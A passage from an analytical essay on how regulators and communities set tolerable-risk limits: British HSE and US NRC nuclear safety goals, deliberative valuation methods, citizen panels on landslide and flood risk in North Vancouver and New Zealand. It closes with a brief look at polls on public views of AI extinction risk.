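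HSE's *Societal Risk* describes how HSE took the unresolved technical questions to a small group of academic, industry and government specialists. A second group represented local planning authorities. Neither group represented residents directly. The specialists discussed, among other things, whether to give large accidents extra weight. Respondents to the consultation had raised questions about this but had not agreed on an answer. A report for the project advised against including such a weight in the calculations. Two years after the consultation, O'Donnell wrote that there were still no widely agreed criteria for societal risk. The project was considering limit lines based on existing reference points, including HSE's 50-death limit.

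### The American 0.1% rule

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) held more rounds of discussion and started with a wider choice of numbers. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history by Hossein Nourbakhsh, describes the process. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety urged it to consider numerical goals, and drafted a set the following year. Industry also made proposals, including two alternative limits from General Atomic, a reactor company, for accidents with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. One allowed 100 eventual deaths from cancer and the other allowed 0.1.

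The NRC held two workshops in 1981 for people from industry, public interest groups, universities and elsewhere. At one, three panels of participants discussed, among other things, what degree of safety was "mandatory or desirable", in the words of the NRC workshop report. The NRC published a draft policy for public comment in February 1982, a revised version for a two-year trial in 1983, and the final policy in 1986.

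The central rule compares a reactor with the dangers people already face. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. If other accidents kill 1 in 2,000 people a year, the goal is 1 in 2 million. A similar rule limits the added risk of fatal cancer to 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. The 0.1% survived every revision, but other parts of the policy changed:

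| | 1982 draft | 1983 trial version | 1986 final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of existing risk | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Area for averaging cancer risk | Within 50 miles | Within 50 miles | Within 10 miles |
| Numerical test for the cost of further safety | For improvements beyond the goals | Mainly where a plant misses a goal | Omitted |
| Goal for a large core melt | Below 1 in 10,000 a year | Below 1 in 10,000 a year | Omitted |

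Reducing the radius from 50 miles to ten may have mattered more than changing the percentage would have. If people are evenly spread, 25 times as many live within 50 miles of a plant as within ten. Averaging the risk over the smaller area could therefore make the goal up to 25 times stricter if nearly all the cancers occurred within ten miles. A steering group of NRC staff recommended the smaller area, and the advisory committee agreed.

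The NRC justified 0.1% by saying it was low enough to expect that people near a plant "would have no special concern" about living there. A survey of reactors' neighbours could have tested this prediction. The rule also makes the goal depend on unrelated dangers. If better cars halved the risk of death from other accidents, the goal for reactors would become twice as strict, even if the neighbours' views had not changed.

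Neither number limits the total harm from a large accident. The advisory committee pointed out that the cancer rule limits individual risk, because it does not depend on how many people are affected. A plant with a million neighbours can meet it as easily as one with 10,000, though at the same individual risk it would cause 100 times as many deaths. The NRC had a separate goal for society as a whole but put no number on it. The risk was to be comparable to or less than that of generating electricity by competing methods. The NRC left sabotage out of the goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. The advisory committee had also discussed the loss of farmland or an important aquifer, which are among the hardest harms to undo, but proposed no limit.

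### Who replies, and what silence means

A consultation is open to everyone but attracts people with a reason to reply. Suppose a regulator considers halving the risk limit for a plant with 10,000 neighbours, each of whom has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed by it each year. The change would prevent one death every two years. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £1 million a year, or £100 for each neighbour. If compliance also costs the operator £1 million a year, the operator has 10,000 times as much at stake as any one neighbour, and it can pay someone to write a detailed response.

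Such replies can still represent many people. A trade union may have thousands of members who work at hazardous sites, and a council answers to local voters. But a union's support for considering societal risk doesn't show that its members would accept a particular probability of death.

There were also too few lay replies to reveal much disagreement. If the eight members of the public who replied in 2007 had been a random sample, their unanimous approval of a limit would have shown only, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 31% of the public would reject it. They were not a random sample, so even unanimous approval would not have supported that conclusion.

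Those who do reply are reacting to a figure officials have already chosen. A draft limit may pull their answers towards it, as the first card did in the British survey on the value of safety, and the comparisons printed next to it may also influence them. HSE observed that its limit of 1 in 10,000 matched the average risk of death on the roads, but it could equally have described the limit as 1,000 times the risk of death by lightning. The 0.1% rule survived four years of revisions. Commenters may have anchored on the first draft or may have thought 0.1% was sensible, and the consultation cannot separate these explanations.

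Most people never reply to public consultations, and someone who has never heard of the 1 in 10,000 limit has not consented to it by staying silent. Of the thousands who downloaded the 2007 document, those who didn't reply may have agreed, lost interest or thought a reply would make no difference. Defenders of the British limits can argue that campaigners and newspapers would have protested if the figures had been far out of line with public opinion. The lack of protest is some evidence against strong opposition among people who follow the subject.

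### Authority from elected government

Regulators can reasonably answer much of this by saying that they never meant a consultation to be a vote. HSE wrote in 1992 that society could settle questions about major risks only "by public discussion and through our representative institutions and legal processes". Ministers answered to Parliament for nuclear safety. The Commission that oversaw HSE included members representing employers, employees, local authorities and the public. In the United States, Congress required "adequate protection" of public health and safety but left the regulator to decide what that meant in practice.

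On this view, a consultation exists to find mistakes and make officials explain their reasoning. The British ones did both, and also gave Barnes a published figure to challenge. But legal authority to set a limit does not show that people tolerate the risk, since a government can lawfully approve a power station that most voters dislike.

The answer also assumes that elected politicians have considered the number. Fingleton found that British ministers had in effect left the question to regulators. Congress had done the same. If politicians merely leave an official figure alone, that is no better evidence of public tolerance than people not answering a consultation.

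### Where the limits stand

The NRC still uses its 0.1% rule, mainly to test whether its regulations are strict enough. According to the NRC history, the commissioners thought in 1990 that risk estimates were still too uncertain to make the numerical goals licensing requirements. A sample of plants appeared to do better than the goals required, but the commissioners were unsure whether this meant the regulations were too strict. The history traces the policy's use up to the framework for advanced reactors.

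Britain's 2001 framework is also still in use. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates nuclear sites, treats tolerability of risk as central to its decisions and says that its own guidance does not replace HSE's document. The government has promised to act on all of Fingleton's recommendations, including that the government itself should define tolerable risk. It expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*. In September 2026, however, Wangmo reported an assessment by the Centre for British Progress that there had been significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations.

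ONR has consulted on new Safety Assessment Principles, which its inspectors use to judge whether a nuclear site is safe enough. nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) carries the invitation to operators, industry bodies and the public, who could respond from 27 July to 18 September, with a final version due in December. Respondents had to comment while some of the government's promised clarifications of risk definitions were overdue. In 1992, HSE had insisted that the account of tolerable risk be published first and that the detailed principles follow from it.

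## Valuing safety through group deliberation

In a public consultation, people react to an official figure and rarely hear one another's arguments. Some researchers instead recruit people, give them information and time, and let them discuss a question before they answer it, a method economists call deliberative valuation. Much of the case for it comes from psychology experiments, which suggest that people have no price in mind for a rare disaster until someone asks for one.

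### Prices that people construct while answering

Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, argued that people can care strongly about something without having thought about its value in money. Shoppers know roughly what groceries are worth to them because they buy them often. They have less practice with cars and houses, and none with clean air or wilderness. If a survey asks for a price anyway, people construct one on the spot from cues in the question. The argument is about nature, but it should apply equally to protection from a reactor accident, which people have no practice buying either.

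In one of their examples, a 1979 study, people judged how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society by comparing it with a standard loss. The loss was $1 million for one group and $10,000 for another, so the second group should have given multipliers 100 times higher. Instead, the multipliers were almost the same. The groups rated a death caused by alcohol at 0.91 times the larger loss and 0.89 times the smaller one, or $910,000 and $8,900. Both groups largely agreed on which deaths were worse, and put nuclear accidents and pesticides near the top, but the dollar values depended on the standard loss the researchers had chosen.

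If the question always helps to create the answer, there is no existing price for a better survey to uncover. Gregory and colleagues concluded that survey designers should work like architects instead of archaeologists, and help people build a value they can defend. This is a good argument for slower methods, but those methods are hard to test without a true price to compare the results with. Researchers can still check whether answers are consistent, for example whether people offer to pay more for a larger reduction in risk.

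### From a discussion to a number

The market stall is a simple design that MacMillan, Philip and colleagues (2002) tried out in Scotland in *Valuing the non-market benefits of wild goose conservation*. They asked how much extra tax households would pay each year for ten years to support wild geese. In a market stall, five to ten people meet for an hour, read a folder of information and question a moderator. Each then seals a written bid in an envelope. Over the next week they keep a diary and can discuss the question at home. At a second meeting they ask any remaining questions and bid again. Researchers average the individual bids, as they would in a survey.

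Deliberative monetary valuation is a broader term for methods that use organised discussion to put a value in money. Spash (2007), in *Deliberative Monetary Valuation (DMV) in Practice*, sorts them by who chooses the figure and whose payment it describes:

| | What each person or household pays | What society as a whole pays |
|---|---|---|
| Participants answer separately | Scottish market stall on geese | Oregon workshops on managing a bay |
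| The group answers together | Groups choosing river improvements | Australian panel on national parks |

The 13 members of the Australian panel had to say how high a yearly levy for national parks could go before the public would be no better off than without the planned improvements. They came up with two amounts and voted for one.

To value safety, researchers could divide the average market-stall bid by the reduction in risk, as in an ordinary survey. If a panel instead decides that its city should spend up to £30 million to prevent ten deaths, the value of preventing a fatality is £3 million. The panel's figure already covers the whole city, but it doesn't show how many residents would disagree.

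Gregory and colleagues proposed breaking the question into parts instead. In their structured workshops, an analyst would:

1. Meet three to ten small groups with different interests, such as environmental campaigners and local businesses, and list everything they value about the decision.
2. Ask them to score each outcome from 0 to 100 and to weight the outcomes against one another.
3. Add up the weighted scores for each option, and convert them into money if necessary.
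4. Vary the scores and weights to see how much the result changes.

Suppose a group considers safety measures for a chemical plant that could prevent up to ten deaths, avoid up to 5,000 evacuations and cost up to £50 million. The group gives the full range of deaths a weight of 50, and the full ranges of evacuations and cost 25 each. Since 25 points correspond to £50 million, one point is worth £2 million. Preventing all ten deaths is therefore worth £100 million, or £10 million each. With weights of 40, 20 and 40, preventing each death would be worth £5 million. The workshop mainly produces a ranking of the safety measures, but the value of preventing a death can be calculated from the weights without anyone having to state it.

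Experts supply the probabilities in this method, so participants don't need to grasp how small a 1 in a million chance is. The analyst multiplies each outcome by its probability, so the result accounts correctly for small probabilities. But participants may not agree that a tiny chance of a huge disaster should count in proportion to its probability. Scope insensitivity can also still affect the weights. If the measures could prevent up to 20 deaths instead of 10 and the group still gave deaths a weight of 50, the value of preventing each death would halve.

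People can also find the weighting hard. *MCDA-based deliberation to value health states* describes a pilot workshop in which small groups worked well, but participants struggled with ethical trade-offs despite their background in decision-making and public health.

### Whether the amounts rise or fall

Most experiments on these methods are about the environment, so they are only indirect evidence about safety. In the goose study, MacMillan and colleagues also asked people the same question in home interviews. The table compares about 50 interviewees with about 50 market-stall participants. A definite answer means someone definitely would, or definitely would not, pay a particular amount.

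| | Interview | First meeting | Second meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly amount households would definitely pay | £15.29 | £3.67 | £4.49 |
| Average yearly amount they would probably pay | £23.02 | £12.83 | £8.79 |
| Share of answers that were definite | 75% | 55% | 64% |

The lower market-stall bids may be closer to what people would actually pay, because survey answers are usually two to ten times higher than real payments. But discussion may not have lowered the bids, since market-stall participants also had more time and information, and they bid in secret while interviewees answered aloud. During the week between meetings, 37% of participants changed the most they would definitely pay, but about as many went up as down. The interviewees' greater certainty isn't necessarily a good sign, since one of them admitted avoiding the "uncertain" options for fear of prolonging the interview.

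Dietz, Stern and Dan (2009), in *How Deliberation Affects Stated Willingness to Pay*, ran a cleaner comparison, in which people valued cuts in carbon dioxide emissions either with or without a structured group discussion. Discussion did not change the mean or median amount people were willing to pay, but it did change their reasons. Those who only took the survey thought about what matters when a charity asks for money, while those in groups considered more issues, and ones more relevant to public policy.

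The amounts people offer can also rise after deliberation. Spash describes a Nigerian study in which 108 people attended five hours of sessions on the damage caused by irrigation schemes, and then offered more money than they had offered six months earlier. The sessions concentrated on reasons for taking action, so the increase may be due to persuasion as much as to learning.

The evidence on health is thinner. *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting* reports on a panel of seven people who valued various states of health, discussed them and could then revise their answers. They changed only 16 of 441 answers, and one person made five of those changes.

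In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied over 500 mock juries that had to agree on how much money a defendant should pay as punishment. The juries' awards were systematically higher than the median amount their members had favoured before the discussion. Like valuing safety, punishing a company requires people to turn a judgment about serious harm into money, though the two tasks are not the same.

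### Sensitivity to risk, and refusals

For rare disasters, it matters more whether discussion makes people respond to the size of a risk. In the most relevant test, the British project that led to the chained method, group discussion did not eliminate scope insensitivity.

In *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2007) used discussion more narrowly, to help people practise thinking about tiny risks. Working for HSE, they brought together 78 people, usually in groups of four. Participants imagined that their risk of dying in one of two kinds of accident had to rise by 10 in 50 million. They chose which risk would rise, then said how large that increase would have to be before they would switch to the other accident. They compared strategies and cleared up misunderstandings before answering the real questions alone. This seems a sensible use of a group,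 but everybody took part in the discussion, so the study could not measure whether it helped. There is more direct evidence for visual aids such as sheets of dots, which people can use without a group.

None of these experiments compared how well people could distinguish between tiny probabilities before and after discussion, and none included a question about a disaster that could kill thousands of people.

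Discussion has no consistent effect on refusals either. In the Nigerian study, 10% of people first refused to trade on ethical grounds, and most of them changed their minds after the sessions. In an Icelandic study of a dam in a wilderness area, five people first named a sum they would accept as compensation, but after a group discussion and a week to think, they wanted an infinite amount. The Nigerian researchers concluded that the original refusals came from poor understanding. Spash objects that researchers who reason this way are educating people out of values that don't fit the method. Refusals like those in Iceland, which appeared only after people had time to think, are harder to dismiss as confusion.

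Both of those studies were about the environment. The closest case to safety is a Dutch forum about which health care the public should pay for. *The Dutch Citizen Forum on Public Reimbursement of Healthcare* reports that several participants first thought it unacceptable to consider costs, but that participants came to accept that health budgets are limited. They said they had changed their minds because of other people's arguments and personal experiences. The study had no comparison group, so some of them might have reached the same view just by reading about the budget.

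### What can go wrong in a group

Discussion can push people further in the direction they already leaned, which psychologists call group polarisation. When the mock jurors rated how severe a punishment should be, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones. It also made their monetary awards even more erratic. According to Schkade and colleagues, awards generally rose because arguments for a higher sum were more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. Risk limits might become stricter in the same way, since it is awkward to argue in front of strangers for letting more people die. Two panels from the same town could also reach very different limits because the members of one were slightly more worried at the start.

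Secret individual bids, as in the market stall, reduce the pressure to conform. MacMillan and colleagues found no detectable effect of which group a person was in, but they had only eight small groups and could easily have missed one. Changing one's view after a discussion is not always a mistake, since someone who has heard a good argument for a stricter limit ought to move towards it.

Confident speakers may have more influence than their arguments deserve. Bunse, Rendon and Luque (2015), in *What can deliberative approaches bring to the monetary valuation of ecosystem services?*, note that Dietz and colleagues addressed this by having participants write down what mattered to them before the group discussed it. A moderator can also restrain the loudest people, but this gives the organisers more control. According to Spash, the Icelandic researchers expected a good moderator to discredit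 incorrect arguments. MacMillan and colleagues worried that participants might offer what they considered a fair share instead of the most they would pay, and wanted moderators to counter such "strategising". A regulator who ran a panel like this could reasonably be accused of steering it.

Surveys are open to the same accusation, because experts write the questions and respondents cannot challenge them. Panel members can at least question witnesses who disagree with the organisers, but few panels on environmental values have allowed this. Bunse and colleagues reviewed 18 papers that put deliberative valuation into practice, and participants could question witnesses in only two.

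The groups are also small. If 40% of 52 participants favoured a limit, sampling error alone means the share among the public could be anywhere from about 27% to 53%, assuming the 52 answers were independent. If discussion brought each of eight groups to a single view, there would in effect be only eight answers, and the range would be far wider. Gregory and colleagues accept small numbers in exchange for more careful answers. They suggest finding out which judgments affect the result most and then testing those in a large survey, which would also help a regulator defend the figure to people who did not take part.

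### Citizens and customers

The philosopher Mark Sagoff has a more basic objection to treating the answers as prices. He argues that people consider public questions as citizens, so they judge what is right for the community rather than report what they would pay, just as a juror does not decide guilt by working out what a conviction would be worth. *Beyond rationality towards reasonableness* describes the related criticism that ordinary surveys discourage people from considering the needs of society and future generations.

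Some of the experiments support this view. In the study of river improvements, people chose first for themselves and later for their community, including future generations. In the later session, cost no longer significantly affected their choices, so the researchers could not calculate a price. *Examining ecosystem services and disservices through deliberative socio-cultural valuation*, a 2022 study of a park, found that discussion alone changed nothing, but that people valued several things differently when asked to consider future generations. Schubert's respondents also judged human extinction differently when reminded of the long-term future. People's judgments may therefore depend more on whom they think they are speaking for than on whether they have talked to one another.

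Whether people judge a risk as citizens or as passengers could also matter for safety limits. In the HSE report's review of earlier work, Michael Spackman argues that people may care as citizens about the scale of an accident, or whether the risk was chosen, but care less about these when they think of their own safety. A panel of citizens might then want extra protection against large accidents that the same people would not pay for as passengers.

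Sagoff's objection also makes a group's figures hard to use. In *Deliberative Monetary Valuation (DMV) in Theory* (2007), Spash points out that an individual's answer may be a price, a charitable contribution or a judgment about what is fair to pay. Only a price fits the formula for the value of preventing a fatality, and a bid of £20 looks the same in all three cases. Bunse and colleagues found that the field still had no theory for interpreting its figures. In *Environmental valuation analysis, public deliberation, and their pragmatic syntheses* (2001), Niemeyer and Spash had already warned that practical methods can mislead policy if they ignore theory.

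Economists can reply that citizens still have to decide how much to spend on safety, and that any decision implies a price. Sagoff himself did not rule out monetary figures, and suggested that a group could decide what each person should pay. But a regulator who needs a risk limit can avoid much of this difficulty by asking about the risk itself. A group might decide that a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 is too high for people who get nothing from a plant. That is a judgment about what is right, and the regulator could apply it without knowing what anyone would pay.

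## Citizen panels and communities that have set numerical risk limits

In October 2007, the District of North Vancouver in Canada asked eight residents to recommend the maximum probability of death from natural hazards that its people should tolerate.

The District is a municipality of about 84,000 people on sloping ground between the Coast Mountains and the Pacific. From the 1950s to the 1970s, builders often levelled plots by pushing loose soil over the edge of a slope, where heavy rain can make it slide. In January 2005, after prolonged rain, a slope in the Berkley neighbourhood gave way, destroying two homes, killing a woman and seriously injuring her husband. A coroner later called landslides in the area "predictable and preventable".

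### Eight volunteers and 90 survey answers

The six men and two women on the panel were volunteers with backgrounds in fields such as engineering, geology, emergency preparedness and outdoor education. The panel was only partly lay, since a geologist has expert knowledge of landslides. It heard from experts on hazards, risk models, finance and law, and read about the limits used in Britain, Hong Kong and Australia. About 30 residents came to an open house in November and about 20 to a public meeting in December. They worried about the cost of compulsory repairs and the effect on house prices, and pointed out that some owners might want to accept more risk than others.

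The panel also surveyed 78 people online and 12 at the open house. For comparison, the survey gave the yearly risk of death from poisoning (about 1 in 20,000) and from a motor vehicle accident (about 1 in 10,000). Most respondents (72%) placed the tolerable risk from natural hazards between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year. Another 14% chose a higher risk, between 1 in 600 and 1 in 3,700, and the remaining 14% chose 1 in 200,000. Most thought the District should spend no more than C$1 million a year on natural hazards, after reading that C$600,000 would mean a 1% tax increase.

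In April 2008, the panel recommended a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for existing development and 1 in 100,000 for new development. Dercole, the District's public safety manager, explains in *Landslide risk management in the District of North Vancouver* that the limits differ because it is easier to make a building safer before it is built.

Dercole wrote that the 72% supported these recommendations, but the support is weaker than it looks. Someone who would tolerate a risk of at most 1 in 100,000 belongs to the 72%, yet would find the limit for existing homes ten times too loose. Based on the percentages, anywhere from 14% to 86% of respondents could have wanted a stricter limit for those homes. The respondents, about one in 900 residents, had also chosen to take part.

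### From the recommendation to a building permit

Council asked its staff to work out how to apply the limits, and endorsed the resulting policy in November 2009. It covers people who apply to build, extend or subdivide. Under the policy, as Dercole set it out for council, officials may require applicants to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable and also to pass one of two tests:

| | Extensions of up to 25% of floor area | Larger extensions and new development |
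|---|---|---|
| Highest yearly risk of death | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Or: lowest factor of safety of the slope | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Yearly chance of the earthquake the slope must withstand | 1 in 475 | 1 in 2,475 |

An owner who adds 40 square metres to a 200-square-metre house has to meet the looser limit, while one who adds 60 has to meet a limit ten times stricter.

An engineer applies the first test by estimating the risk to the person most exposed. Cowichan Valley Regional District's *Natural Hazard Risk Tolerance Policy* (2019), from elsewhere in British Columbia, describes this as multiplying four probabilities. Suppose a slope fails once in 500 years, the debris reaches the house half the time, the resident is at home half the time, and a resident whose house is hit has a 1 in 5 chance of dying. The yearly risk is 1/500 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/5, or 1 in 10,000, which is just low enough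 for a small extension. A barrier that stopped nine out of ten slides that would otherwise reach the house would lower the risk to 1 in 100,000, which is low enough for a new house.

The second test uses the factor of safety, which is the strength holding a slope up divided by the forces pulling it down. The engineer decides which test suits the site, so some applicants can get a permit without anyone calculating the probability the panel was asked about.

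The District took a different approach to homes whose owners weren't applying for anything. Engineers assessed 322 properties in detail and found that 44 exceeded the risk limit of 1 in 10,000. With help from the province, the District bought eight properties near the 2005 landslide at full market value and demolished the houses. It also improved drainage, and together these measures reduced the number of properties over the limit to 16. The owners of seven properties at the top of the slopes then had to remove loose soil and decaying retaining walls, with practical help from the District. This brought the remaining homes within the limit.

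Residents at the top of the slopes, who expected to pay for the work, tended to say that the engineers had overestimated the risk. Those at the bottom, who lived in the path of the landslides, tended to say that the engineers had underestimated it. Agreeing on a limit had not ended the conflict between the two groups, because people could still argue about which homes exceeded it.

The District of North Vancouver has kept using its limits. BGC Engineering's *Debris Geohazard Risk and Risk Control Assessment* (2017) found that the risk along two creeks still exceeded the limit for existing development. According to the consultant VanDine, the District is one of three jurisdictions in the world with legally binding numerical limits on landslide risk.

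### Whether the panel chose the number

When the District formed the panel, it was already using 1 in 10,000 as an interim limit, and work to make homes safer had begun. Dercole's report to council dates the use of interim criteria to early 2005, but the earlier paper dates it to 2006. The earlier paper says that criteria from other countries were "the starting point for discussion, and, ultimately, are the criteria proposed". *Risk tolerance*, an account on the District of North Vancouver's website, also says the recommendation was to adopt the criteria used in countries such as Australia, Hong Kong and Britain.

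All three places had the same pair of limits, partly because Hong Kong had adapted its criteria from Britain's. The agreement may still have made the figures look well established.

Cowichan Valley gives some idea of what would have happened in North Vancouver without a panel of residents. In 2019 its board adopted a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the advice of BGC Engineering, the firm that had assessed North Vancouver's slopes. The policy left time for stakeholder engagement before a later review. The comparison is imperfect because Cowichan Valley could learn from North Vancouver and did not adopt the stricter figure for new development. Still, a district could evidently reach the main limit without a panel.

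*The district of North Vancouver's landslide management strategy* (Tappenden, 2014) judged the process by four criteria: how representative the participants were, how early they became involved, what information they had and whether they influenced policy. The panel did well on the last two. But Tappenden thought the District could have recruited a somewhat more representative group, and could have let the public help frame the problem before asking for a number. The criticism of the framing seems more serious, because residents at the meetings had talked about repair bills and house prices, which a maximum yearly risk of death doesn't take into account.

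On this evidence, the panel ratified a figure the District had proposed. Its approval is still better evidence of tolerance than silence during a public consultation, because the eight residents studied the limit for about six months, heard their neighbours' objections and were free to reject it. However, they might also have approved a limit three times stricter or looser if the District had started with that one. A council could test this by giving several panels different starting figures and comparing the limits they chose.

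### Thresholds for a region

The Bay of Plenty Regional Council in New Zealand involved the public in developing its thresholds for natural hazard risk. It began revising its natural hazards policy in 2013 and believed it could not decide which risks were acceptable, tolerable or intolerable without public input. *I can live with this* (Kilvington and Saunders, 2015) describes the project that followed, which ran from January to May 2014. *Gaining public input on natural hazard risk and land-use planning* (Kilvington and Saunders, 2019) reports that people in local sessions first learned about the risks and then considered what different levels of tolerance would mean for council policy. The council weighed their views alongside technical advice when it set the thresholds.

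Both papers describe the process as a success, and the resulting policy won a national planning award. But Kilvington and Saunders had helped write the planning method that the council based its approach on, so their assessment is not independent.

The policy sorts risks into high, medium and low. Councils must reduce a high risk to medium or low, and the risk at a newly developed site must be low (Willis, 2020, *Statement of Evidence of Gerard Matthew Willis*). Planners had previously focused on hazards likely to occur within years or decades, such as floods. The new policy can also class a very unlikely event as high risk if it would kill or injure many people.

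Councils then had to apply the policy at Matatā, a coastal settlement that a debris flow had struck in 2005. The Whakatāne District Council classed a yearly risk of death of 0.01% (again 1 in 10,000) or more as high, which covered 45 properties. The assessment used a method from the Australian Geomechanics Society, a professional body, which the regional policy permits as an alternative to its own. Willis cites technical advice that the regional method would also have rated the area as high risk. Even so, people in the region had not chosen the figure that decided which homes were too dangerous.

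Agreeing on a limit is harder for people whose own homes are at stake, as an attempt at Matatā in 2015 shows. *Statement of Evidence of David Stimpson* (Stimpson, 2020) describes a group of ten, including five landowners, a councillor, officials and technical advisers, who met for four full days. They came to understand one another's concerns, but the landowners still disagreed about how large the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate. Some wanted to leave, and others wanted to stay and accept the danger. Most participants agreed that things could not go on as they were and that owners would need money to move. Councillors, previously unconvinced, then accepted the need for a financial package. The group was therefore more useful for deciding how to help people than for finding a limit.

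### Asking how often, or what to do

New Zealand has no nationally agreed way of assessing risk tolerance. The Natural Hazards Commission Toka Tū Ake published a methodology in 2023 to fill this gap and revised it in 2025. Under it, officials decide how many years their decision should cover, then use a scenario to describe what a hazard could do to people, buildings, the economy and the environment. They consider who would pay and who would live with the result, compare the consequences with thresholds, and classify the risk as acceptable, tolerable or intolerable. The thresholds should reflect society's views, and officials should set them independently of any particular risk assessment. In the methodology's examples for planning, the tolerable band runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 deaths per person per year.

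The methodology calls for public engagement but leaves the details to other guidance. It also warns against averaging people's answers without reconciling their views. Its worked example is a volcanic eruption in Auckland with a 10% chance in 50 years, or about 1 in 475 a year. The eruption would cause $21 billion of damage to buildings and infrastructure but no deaths, because people would leave in time. The Commission classed the risk as tolerable, given measures such as evacuation planning, without consulting any Aucklanders. It says this is only an illustration and that a real assessment should involve them.

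*Natural hazard and climate change risk tolerance conversations* (Brown, Horn and colleagues, 2025) gives guidance on how to ask the public about risk tolerance and describes three communities where councils had already done so.

On the Wharekawa Coast, a rural area of about 850 people, a panel of residents helped three councils plan for rising seas. The panel thought that the people who lived with the risk should set the thresholds, so the project surveyed them. A booklet for each stretch of coast described what a moderate and a major coastal flood would do to its homes, farmland, roads, recreation and services. Residents marked how often they could tolerate each kind of damage, on a scale from once in 200 years to once every 2.4 months. Panel members often helped their neighbours fill in the booklets.

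The technical team took the median answer for each stretch of coast, rounding up to be cautious if it fell between two options. They then used projections of sea-level rise to estimate when floods would become that frequent. Suppose five residents could tolerate losing their road once in 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 years respectively, making the median once in 20 years. If the road now floods once in 50 years and rising seas will make that once in 20 years by 2055, the councils have until 2055 to act, but two of the five residents would find the flooding too frequent before then.

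This question avoids tiny probabilities of death. People had lived through recent floods and could imagine one every ten years. The method would work less well for much rarer disasters, since nobody could ask for better protection than one flood in 200 years, where the scale stopped. The booklets also stated what the councils and transport agencies were prepared to tolerate, which may have influenced the answers. Residents told the councils that they worried most about flooding from rivers, but the scenarios described flooding from the sea.

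Debris flows and falling rocks threaten homes and businesses at Gorge Road in Queenstown. At the first public meeting, residents objected to being asked what risk was acceptable instead of being told their options. The council changed its approach, and more than 50 people came to drop-in sessions where they could study maps, question engineers and write down what mattered most to them. In smaller workshops, grouped by level of risk, participants then filled in a questionnaire and divided tokens between four options, which ranged from leaving things as they were to removing vulnerable buildings.

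The council treated a token for removing buildings as indirect evidence that the participant found the risk intolerable, and a token for the status quo as indirect evidence that they found it tolerable. This inference is weak because Gorge Road was one of the few places in Queenstown with fairly cheap housing, so someone who found the risk intolerable might still have voted against removal because they had nowhere else to live. The process had also not settled who would pay. Almost nobody accepted the risk without some protection, but views differed as much within each risk zone as between zones. The process produced no numerical limit, and the council agreed to investigate a mixture of engineering, planning controls and removal.

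Amberley Beach, a settlement of 109 properties, held 16 meetings without taking a vote. Council staff presented their flood estimates, and residents compared them with their own photographs and memories. Everyone could see how much each form of protection would add to their local taxes. The residents agreed to maintain the existing sea bank for now and plan for eventually moving away, which residents had suggested. The plan relies on triggers, which are events that show it is time for the next step. This kind of limit needs no probability, but it only works for a hazard that gets worse gradually and gives warning.

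### What made the limits usable

North Vancouver and the Wharekawa Coast both produced numerical limits. In each place, people were judging a local hazard they could picture, and engineers could estimate how often it would occur. In North Vancouver, engineers could then show a homeowner which repairs would bring a house within the limit. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would have been little use if estimates for the same house had ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million.

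Comparisons with familiar risks made a small probability easier to judge. However, the figure for road deaths in North Vancouver's survey matched the District's interim limit, so it may have steered people towards that limit.

What happened afterwards depended on the authority and on money for buyouts. North Vancouver could refuse permits, make owners repair their slopes and buy houses, for which it paid full market value. The councils on the Wharekawa Coast adopted the community's plan without committing to any of its actions, although floods on some stretches had already passed the residents' threshold. The landowners at Matatā had to discuss how much risk they could accept before anyone had offered to buy them out.

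Brown and colleagues point out that similar thresholds for the risk of death led to different responses: compulsory relocation at Matatā, protective works at a gondola in Queenstown and planning controls below the cliffs of Christchurch.

None of these communities set its own limit on accidents that kill many people at once. North Vancouver's figures cover only individual risk. Cowichan Valley has a limit for groups, in the form of an F-N graph, but the consultants supplied it. The communities could also correct a limit that turned out to be wrong. Dercole expected North Vancouver to revise its criteria as it gained experience, and nearly everyone in the District would survive another landslide like the one in 2005 and could take part in the revision.

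## What surveys have found about tolerance of AI catastrophe

The communities that set limits on risk from landslides and floods knew the hazard, and engineers could tell them how often to expect it. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe. Pollsters often ask people how likely they think one is or how worried they are, but neither answer shows how much risk people would accept. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 may find that intolerable, while someone who puts it at 20% may think the benefits are worth it.

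People can think AI is likely to cause human extinction without ranking it among their main concerns. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered American voters polled thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. "Don't care" may be too harsh, since a voter can fear extinction and still find the rent more urgent. The wording of such questions also affects what can be concluded from the answers. In Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), 25% believed that AI presents a risk of human extinction within 20 years, but even a person who thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000 could truthfully agree with that.

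Estimates of likelihood can also change within an hour. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a Harvard event at which Soares argued that advanced AI could kill everyone. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The respondents chose to attend, so they don't represent the public. The talk may also have changed their estimates of the risk without changing how much risk they would tolerate.

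### Conditions without a number

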